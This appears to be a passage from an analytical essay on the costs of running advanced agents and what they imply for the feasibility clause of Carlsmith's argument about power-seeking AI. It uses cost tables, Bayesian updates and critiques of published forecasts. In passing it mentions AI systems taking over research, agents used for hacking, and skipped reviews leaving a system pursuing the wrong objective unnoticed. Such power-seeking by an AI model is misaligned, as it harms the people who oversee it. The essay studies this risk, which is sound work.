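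An agent's hourly cost also depends on how much work it does. Sacra describes a search of biological data in which about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens over 21 hours. If all of them ran throughout, each used about 10,500 tokens an hour. Even if every token were billed at $50 per million, Fable 5.1's rate for output, each agent would cost about 53 cents an hour. A budget for "a million agents" is therefore hard to interpret unless it states how many tokens each agent uses per hour.

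A compute shortage could keep buyers who own no chips from achieving these numbers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated that demand at current prices was 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second and growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI puts the yearly growth in supply at 3- to 4-fold. If both rates held for a year, the ratio of demand to supply would rise about 2.5- to 3.3-fold. This is uncertain, as the wide range of the demand estimate shows. More recent data put the yearly growth in capacity for running agents at 4.6-fold, which is still well short of tenfold.

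Anthropic's accounts show some signs of a computing shortage. Sacra attributes most of the fall in the company's margin to $5 billion of computing bought on short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts. Any shortage hadn't yet raised prices for customers, since price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million in the same quarter.

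Even a severe shortage would affect some users more than others. If prices rose, the least valuable uses would stop first, and a government that wanted agents for hacking or weapons research could outbid a company that wanted them for routine correspondence. Access to the chips themselves is a tighter constraint. Epoch AI found that four chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, received more than 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and advanced chip packaging in 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the largest known centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. So reading (c) may hold for a few American companies years before it holds for most governments.

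### Work that lasts for weeks

Benchmarks tend to use tasks that an agent can finish in hours and a program can check, and much of the best cost evidence comes from software. An APS system would have to pursue plans over weeks or months, in areas such as strategy and persuasion where nobody can quickly tell whether a decision was good.

Even within one AI company, agents' success rates vary widely by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. If each attempt cost the same, a successful coding task would cost about three times as much as a successful check. Stewart adds that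 models could not yet automate AI research, according to a newer test, Epoch AI's InnovationEval.

Long projects also need checks along the way. Suppose a project has 100 steps that each cost $10 in inference, and each step has a 2% chance of introducing a mistake that spoils everything after it. A reviewer charges $86, as in GDPval, and sends the agent back to the previous review whenever the work contains a mistake. With a review every m steps, the expected cost is

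(100/m) × (10m + 86) / 0.98^m

| Steps between reviews | Expected cost of the project |
|---|---|
| 1 | $9,800 |
| 10 | $2,280 |
| 20 | $2,140 |
| 100 | $8,190 |

Based on tokens alone, the estimated cost would be $1,000. Reviews and repeated work at least double that, and badly timed reviews raise it eight- to tenfold. The real cost of infrequent reviews would be higher, because reading 100 steps of work takes longer than reading one.

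The cost of mistakes that the reviewer misses is harder to estimate. If the reviewer checks the work every 20 steps and overlooks a fifth of the flawed stretches, the project's cost appears to fall to $1,950 because the agent repeats less work. But 38% of the finished projects contain at least one hidden flaw. Such a flaw may cost some money in a business plan, but it could expose the whole operation in an attack on a defended network.

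These additional costs make reading (b), under which the AI must be cheaper than people, harder to satisfy than benchmark costs suggest. The difference should shrink as systems improve, because a system that outperforms the best human experts may also be better than they are at finding its own mistakes. Keeping an agent running between steps also costs very little. Sacra reports that Anthropic charges $0.08 per hour of activity to host one, or about $700 for a full year of continuous activity, on top of tokens. Operators can also save money by skipping reviews, which makes it less likely that anyone will notice a system pursuing the wrong objective. The cost of supervision is therefore a weak reason to expect dangerous systems to be unaffordable.

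### What companies already pay

The amount companies choose to spend on AI is a useful check on all these estimates. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, and the heaviest users reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year, twice the $300,000 salary that METR assumed for a junior AI researcher.

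OpenAI does not pay list prices to use its own models, so its actual expense is probably lower. When chips are scarce, however, list prices are a reasonable measure of the revenue it gives up by using capacity it could have sold to customers. It gives up very little if the chips would otherwise be idle.

The spending shows that a leading company can afford frontier agents on a large scale and thinks they are worth having, even though they fail at more than half of the longer tasks. This supports reading (a) for running costs, and it shows that such a company may accept a cost that looks high beside a salary. It is weaker evidence for reading (b). The researchers still work there and use the agents to get more done, so the figure does not show that agents do a researcher's job for less than a researcher. The level of spending is also not settled. Epoch AI found in October that OpenAI researchers'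 spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. Six more doublings from $2,400 would bring the median to about $154,000 a day, which OpenAI would surely not accept without far better results.

Few other employers have OpenAI's reasons to spend this much. Its AI researchers are expensive, it owns the model, and faster research could help it stay ahead of its rivals. At GDPval's average wage of $54 an hour, $2,400 would buy 44 hours of human work, so an ordinary firm that spent that much per employee each day would need more than an extra week of work from each of them every day to break even. ITPro reports that Microsoft and a growing number of other companies are trying to control costs by discouraging "tokenmaxxing", or very heavy use of AI by employees.

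Still, more than 11,900 outside customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September, and they averaged about $2.2 million, according to Sacra. The five largest provided about a quarter of nine-month revenue, an average of $1.7 billion each. Some of these companies probably resell the models inside their own products, so their bills partly reflect what thousands of smaller buyers will pay.

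### How soon others could run similar systems

Open-weight models let other actors avoid the cost of building a model entirely. Epoch AI reported in June that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months on a measure of general capability since January 2026. In October it put the lag at six to seven months for hacking, which matters more to the argument about power.

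These models come from companies with much smaller AI businesses. Six leading Chinese developers, several of which release open weights, together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Stewart. AI revenue is an imperfect guide to their budgets, since Alibaba and ByteDance can draw on other businesses. Still, the short delay suggests that following the leaders costs far less than leading. If the same pattern held for APS systems, only one or two companies might be able to afford the first, but a similar system would be available to everyone else within a year.

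That pattern might not hold. The delay is measured with test scores, and small models often do better on tests than in real work. A developer who would otherwise release an APS system's weights might also choose to keep them private, or a government might order it to.

An organisation that has a model's weights still needs chips to run it. Kimi K3, an open model that Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each, far more than any ordinary computer has. Most users would have to rent access, which Sacra notes American companies such as Fireworks already sell. Smaller or more efficient models need less hardware. The same hardware can run about 30 to 60 times as many copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro as of Fable 5. If that efficiency brought the cost down to $1 per agent-hour, an organisation with $10 million a year could keep about 1,100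 copies running day and night.

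## Turning cost evidence into a probability for the clause

Cost evidence affects premise 1 only through the feasibility clause, so it helps to split the premise into two factors:

P(premise 1) = P(capability) × P(affordable | capability)

P(capability) is the chance that APS systems become possible by the deadline, at any price. P(affordable | capability) is the chance that, if they do, they also meet the chosen reading of the clause by then. P(capability) comes from forecasts of AI progress, and someone studying costs can take it as given.

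### Affordability as a delay

A system that costs too much when it first appears will probably get cheaper, so the question is mostly when it will become affordable. The starting gap G is the cost of the first APS system divided by the highest cost at which the clause holds. The delay L is how long falling costs take to close that gap, or zero if G is 1 or less. If the capability arrives at time t, premise 1 becomes true at t + L.

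Suppose there is a 60% chance that the capability arrives in the ten years before a deadline, spread evenly at six percentage points a year. If a system takes three years after arrival to become affordable, only arrivals in the first seven years count, and the probability of premise 1 falls to 42%. If the 60% is instead spread over the first five years, any system that arrives becomes affordable before the deadline, and the probability stays at 60%. If it is spread evenly over the last five years, at 12 points a year, only the first two of those years count, and the probability is 24%.

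Nobody will know the delay exactly in advance. When arrivals spread evenly over Y years, though, only the average delay matters, with any delay longer than Y counted as Y:

P(affordable | capability) = 1 − E[min(L, Y)] / Y

A 50% chance of no delay and a 50% chance of a six-year delay therefore give the same 42% as a certain three-year delay. For the same reason, a small chance of a very long delay can matter more than the typical delay.

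The starting gap and the arrival date are probably linked. A developer who achieves the capability early by spending heavily on inference will start with a larger gap but have longer to close it. The calculations below treat gap and date as independent, which probably makes them slightly too pessimistic.

Carlsmith's deadline of 2070 is about 43 years away. If the capability is equally likely to arrive at any time before then, and becomes affordable three years after it arrives, P(affordable | capability) is 93%. If it is most likely to arrive in the next decade, as many forecasters now expect, the probability is close to 100% unless something keeps the cost high permanently.

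### Applying the model to each reading

Under reading (a), P(affordable | capability) is 1 if P(capability) comes from a forecast of when a developer will build an APS system, because building one means somebody has paid for it. The probability can be lower only if the forecast concerns when people will know how to build one, because training it could then cost more than anyone can afford.

For reading (b), G is the ratio of AI cost to human cost on work that confers power, and the evidence allows a very wide range of values. On METR's software tasks, successful runs near a model's time horizon cost about 3% of the human price, which would mean no gap. On ARC-AGI-1, however, o3-preview's top score cost about 900 times the human price.

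Reading (c) derives the target cost from a budget. Leaving aside chip supply, an actor with $10 billion a year that wants to run 20,000 copies continuously can pay about $57 an hour for each. If the first system costs $50 an hour, there is no gap. If it costs $5,000 an hour, it exceeds the target by a factor of about 88.

The table uses invented but reasonable chances for each gap. It assumes a 25% chance that costs fall threefold a year, a 50% chance of fivefold and a 25% chance of tenfold. P(capability) is 60% throughout, and the last three columns give the probability of premise 1 for different arrival dates within the ten years.

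| Reading | Chance of each starting gap | Average delay | Arrivals spread evenly | All in the first five years | All in the last five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Affordable once | None 90%, tenfold 10% | 0.1 years | 59% | 60% | 58% |
| (b) Cheaper than people | None 40%, tenfold 40%, 1,000-fold 20% | 1.5 years | 51% | 59% | 43% |
| (c) Affordable in bulk | None 50%, tenfold 30%, 100-fold 20% | 1.0 years | 54% | 60% | 47% |

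To see which input matters most, take reading (b) with arrivals spread evenly, which gives 51%, and change one input at a time:

| Input | Unfavourable value | Result | Favourable value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting gap | Always 1,000-fold | 33% | None | 60% |
| Arrival dates | All in the last five years | 43% | All in the first five years | 59% |
| Yearly fall in cost | Always threefold | 47% | Always tenfold | 54% |

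The estimate depends most on the starting gap between an APS system's cost and the human price, and least on how fast costs fall each year. Researchers have many estimates of the yearly fall but no direct measurement of the gap, because they can't measure what an APS system costs before one exists. They can measure how far above the human price the leading models start when they first manage a new kind of difficult work, and that would probably improve the estimate more than another study of price trends.

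The model has to include separately the chance that the cost always stays too high, for example because most of it is for laboratory experiments. If that chance were 10%, the 51% probability would fall to 46%.

### How far a cost report should move the estimate

Most people who read an evaluation report already have some estimate of P(affordable | capability). Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

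new odds = old odds × P(report | affordable) / P(report | not affordable)

A report is strong evidence only if it would be much more likely with the clause true than with it false, or the reverse. Suppose an analyst starts with an 80% probability that the clause is true, which is odds of 4 to 1. The likelihoods below are invented.

| Report | Chance of it if APS systems will be affordable | Chance of it if they won't | New estimate |
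|---|---|---|---|
| A leading model does hours-long tasks far more cheaply than people | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| The same test finds that it doesn't | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| A record score costs 900 times the human price | 70% | 80% | 78% |
| Years later, the cheapest way to get that score costs nearly as much | 5% | 50% | 29% |

Finding that today's models are cheap to run raises the estimate only a little. They could easily be cheap even if APS systems are not, because an APS system has to be more reliable and may need expensive experiments. The analyst also gave a low-cost finding an 84% probability beforehand, so getting one couldn't change the estimate much. A high-cost finding from the same test would have been a surprise and lowered the estimate by 30 points.

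A record score achieved at a very high price barely changes the probability estimate, because high initial prices are normal, but a price that stays high for years lowers the estimate sharply.

The likelihoods also depend on the reading. Under reading (a), almost any report of a completed run is about equally likely in both columns, so the analyst should barely update. Under reading (b), a report on hacking or research that includes failures and review should count for more than a report on short questions with known answers.

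Ten reports of cheap results are also much weaker than they look. If each were independent and 1.5 times as likely when APS systems will be affordable, ten of them would raise 80% to 99.6%. But reports about the same trend tend to be right or wrong together. A standard approximation replaces n reports with

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.8, ten reports are worth about 1.2, and the estimate rises only to 87%, one point more than after a single report.

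Correlations that high are plausible because many of the estimates rest on the same list prices for the same few companies' models, and some use each other's results. Better confirmation would come from data with different weaknesses, such as energy measurements, developers' accounts or trials in fields other than software.

### A forecast that gave cost its own step

Few forecasters have put an explicit number on affordability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, their 2023 entry in an Open Philanthropy contest. Their forecast covers only AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and excludes "expensive superhuman AGI". Their criterion is a stricter version of reading (b), since an APS system needs to excel only at some tasks that confer power.

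Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divided the forecast into ten steps, each conditional on the earlier ones, and multiplied their probabilities to get 0.4%. The least likely step, at 16%, is that the cost of inference falls below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human worker. Without that step the total would be about six times higher, at 2.5%, which is still low because of the other nine steps.

They based the 16% on the human brain, which they assumed performs the equivalent of 10^20 to 10^21 arithmetic operations per second. They gave equal odds to several levels of computation an AGI might need, and estimated for each level how likely chips were to become cheap enough by 2043. Weighted by those odds, the estimates add up to 15.6%. The lowest level contributes 9.8 points of that, nearly two-thirds, so the result depends heavily on how likely an AGI is to need much less computation than a brain.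 Doubling the odds of the lowest level would raise the estimate to about 24%.

A rough calculation shows why the higher levels seem very unlikely to meet the cost target. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second. If one rents for $2 an hour, 10^20 operations per second cost $200,000 an hour, or 8,000 times the target. If hardware improved by 30% a year and nothing else changed, closing that gap would take 34 years.

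Later evidence suggests that the brain's computation is a poor guide to the cost of useful work. In Jaffe and Sherburn's AI research tasks, a run by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 and did at least as well as about 77 hours of expert work, which comes to about $3.70 per hour of expert work replaced. The corresponding figure for METR's tasks is $3.60, or 3% of a $120 hourly wage. At H100 prices, $3.70 buys about 1/50,000 of the computation a brain would perform in an hour at the lower of the two rates.

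This doesn't refute the step. Current systems fall short of doing nearly all valuable work, and the abilities they lack may need far more computation. The low figures also leave out the cost of reviewing the work, and multiplying METR's $3.60 an hour by eight to allow for failed runs would give about $29, slightly above the target.

Still, 16% now looks much too low, because this step already assumes the algorithms exist. If the first system able to do all this work costs a hundred times as much as Opus 5.5, or $370 an hour, its cost would have to fall about fifteenfold to reach $25. That would take 1.7 years if costs fall fivefold a year, or 2.5 years if they fall threefold. If the system is equally likely to arrive at any time in the 17 years left until 2043, P(affordable | capability) would be 85% to 90%. To justify a figure near 16%, one would have to believe that the missing abilities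 require computation on the scale of a whole brain and that better software will do little to reduce it.

### Cost and speed in AI 2027

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, treated affordability as a delay. They forecast when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", in support of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. To meet their definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. This requirement resembles reading (c) because it concerns how much work an actor's hardware can support.

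One of their two methods starts from the date at which AI systems reach the level of the best humans on a set of AI research tasks. It then adds time for seven gaps, one of which is cost and speed. Others include handling large codebases and working without automatic feedback. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch supplied a third set of estimates. The last column below compares each forecaster's median for cost and speed with the sum of their seven medians.

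| Forecaster | Median delay for cost and speed | 80% range | Share of all seven gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 6.9 months | 1 to 48 | 16% |
| Jurkovic | 6 months | 1 to 36 | 18% |
| FutureSearch | 13.5 months | 4.5 to 36 | 18% |

These are months of progress at the 2024 pace, so they would take less time if AI sped up its own development.

For most purposes, the medians understate the delay. Lifland's range comes from a lognormal distribution, whose long upper tail raises the average to about 22 months, three times the median of 6.9. In the example with a 60% chance spread over ten years, a delay of exactly 6.9 months would lower the probability by 3.5 percentage points. Using the whole distribution, read as calendar months, would lower it by about 9.

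Lifland started from Epoch AI's 2025 estimates of falling token prices, with a median of 50-fold a year, and from a steeper fall on the research tasks, where costs dropped about tenfold in four months. A 30-fold fall in cost would then take between four months and a year and a half. But the definition also requires speed, and in a correction added in December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic said that Lifland should have considered speed and the number of copies together. Working 30 times as fast is worth more than having 30 times as many workers, so they counted it as a 900-fold (30²) increase in labour. Multiplying by 30 for the copies gives a 27,000-fold increase, which would mean a delay of 0.7 years with the research-task data and 1.9 years with Epoch AI's.

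The assumed rate of 50-fold a year is well above the 5- to 10-fold that seems typical of benchmark scores. At those slower rates, a 30-fold fall takes 18 to 25 months. But starting from human cost, as this method does, was too pessimistic, because METR's agents were already about 30 times cheaper than people in the median case and perhaps 5 to 10 times cheaper on average, as Lifland and Jurkovic noted themselves. Their other method, which extends METR's time-horizon trend, allowed for this and used a median of only four months.

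Redwood Research's ratio of 3%, published a year later, is almost the same as "30 times cheaper", but both figures come from METR's runs, so the later one is not independent confirmation. The average is more relevant to a buyer than the median, and an average of 5 to 10 times cheaper means a cost ratio of 10% to 20%.

The forecast also shows how easily cost can enter twice. The earlier milestones already require the AI to match people on cost and speed, so the separate delay should cover only the improvement from there. Yet Jurkovic's reasoning includes a guess that the first capable systems will be prohibitively expensive and need to become 10 to 100 times cheaper to compete with an engineer. A system like that would not have passed the earlier milestones, so at least part of this delay belongs to them. (Jurkovic also thought it possible that developers would keep costs low throughout and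 that the first such systems would be cheap.)

### What reviewers and superforecasters gave premise 1

Carlsmith's reviewers and the superforecasters each gave a single probability for the whole premise. Estimates from twelve reviewers of the original report ranged from 10% to over 99%, with a median of 70%. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters first answered alone, and their estimates ranged from 5% to 91.5%, with a median of 67.5%. They then discussed the questions, others joined them, and everyone had a chance to revise their estimates. The median in May 2023 was 80%.

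Very little of this disagreement seems to be about money. In Carlsmith's summary of the reviewers' main objections, the three who gave 30% or less all expected AI progress to take longer, and no reviewer objected that the systems would cost too much. Reading the 10% as a judgement that APS systems will be unaffordable would be a mistake.

High answers are more informative about cost than low ones. A forecaster who answers 80% must think affordability is at least 80% likely given the capability, but one who answers 10% could put that probability anywhere from 10% to 100%.

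In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021), who gave premise 1 a probability of 25%, argued that governments could stop a dangerous system by cutting off its computing power. Carlsmith replied that the largest computing costs are in training, so a trained system might be a serious threat without a large share of the world's computers. His reply suggests he saw building the system as the main expense, but it was about control and doesn't explain his 65%.

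### Counting cost only once

An analyst can multiply P(affordable | capability) by a forecast of advanced AI only if the forecast concerns capability at any price, and many don't. Carlsmith's evidence for premise 1 includes a model by Ajeya Cotra. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra estimated how much computation AGI would need, how fast the available computation was growing after allowing for efficiency, and when there would be enough. The cost of chips helps determine how much computation is available, so the forecast already accounts for a large part of the building cost. Carlsmith also cites a survey of AI researchers whose question incorporates reading (b).

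Multiplying Carlsmith's 65% by an affordability factor of 85% would give 55% and cut the overall risk from 5.1% to 4.4%. Some of that reduction would probably double-count doubts he had already included in the 65%. Running cost is the part of affordability most likely to be missing from his estimate, so any adjustment should be smaller and cover only that.

Cost can also affect premise 2, which is about incentives. Suppose APS systems have a 65% chance of becoming possible and, if they do, an 80% chance of becoming cheaper than people. Suppose too that strong incentives to build them are 90% likely if they are cheaper and 40% likely if they are not.

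| Method | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (a) | 65% | 80% | 52% |
| Reading (b), with premise 2 adjusted | 52% | 90% | 47% |
| Reading (b), with premise 2 left at 80% | 52% | 80% | 42% |

The 80% for premise 2 averages over cheap and expensive systems, so keeping it unchanged under reading (b) counts the same doubt twice. The remaining difference between 52% and 47% is real and comes from expensive systems that a state or company would want despite the cost. Reading (b) excludes these systems from the argument, although they could still be dangerous.

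The same mistake can push the estimate up. An analyst who learns that AI does research at 3% of the human price might raise the probability of both premises, premise 1 because the systems look affordable and premise 2 because they look attractive. Under reading (b), this evidence should raise only the probability of premise 1, because premise 2 already assumes that the systems are cheap. Under reading (a), it should mainly raise the probability of premise 2.

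Assuming that an expensive first system will always be too expensive is a larger error than either of these. If the first system cost 900 times the human price, it would take 6.2 years to reach that price at the threefold annual rate of decline. In the ten-year example under reading (b), this wait would cut the probability of premise 1 from 60% to 23%, but an analyst who took the initial price as final would put it at zero. With arrivals spread evenly until 2070, the same wait would reduce the probability by only about a seventh.
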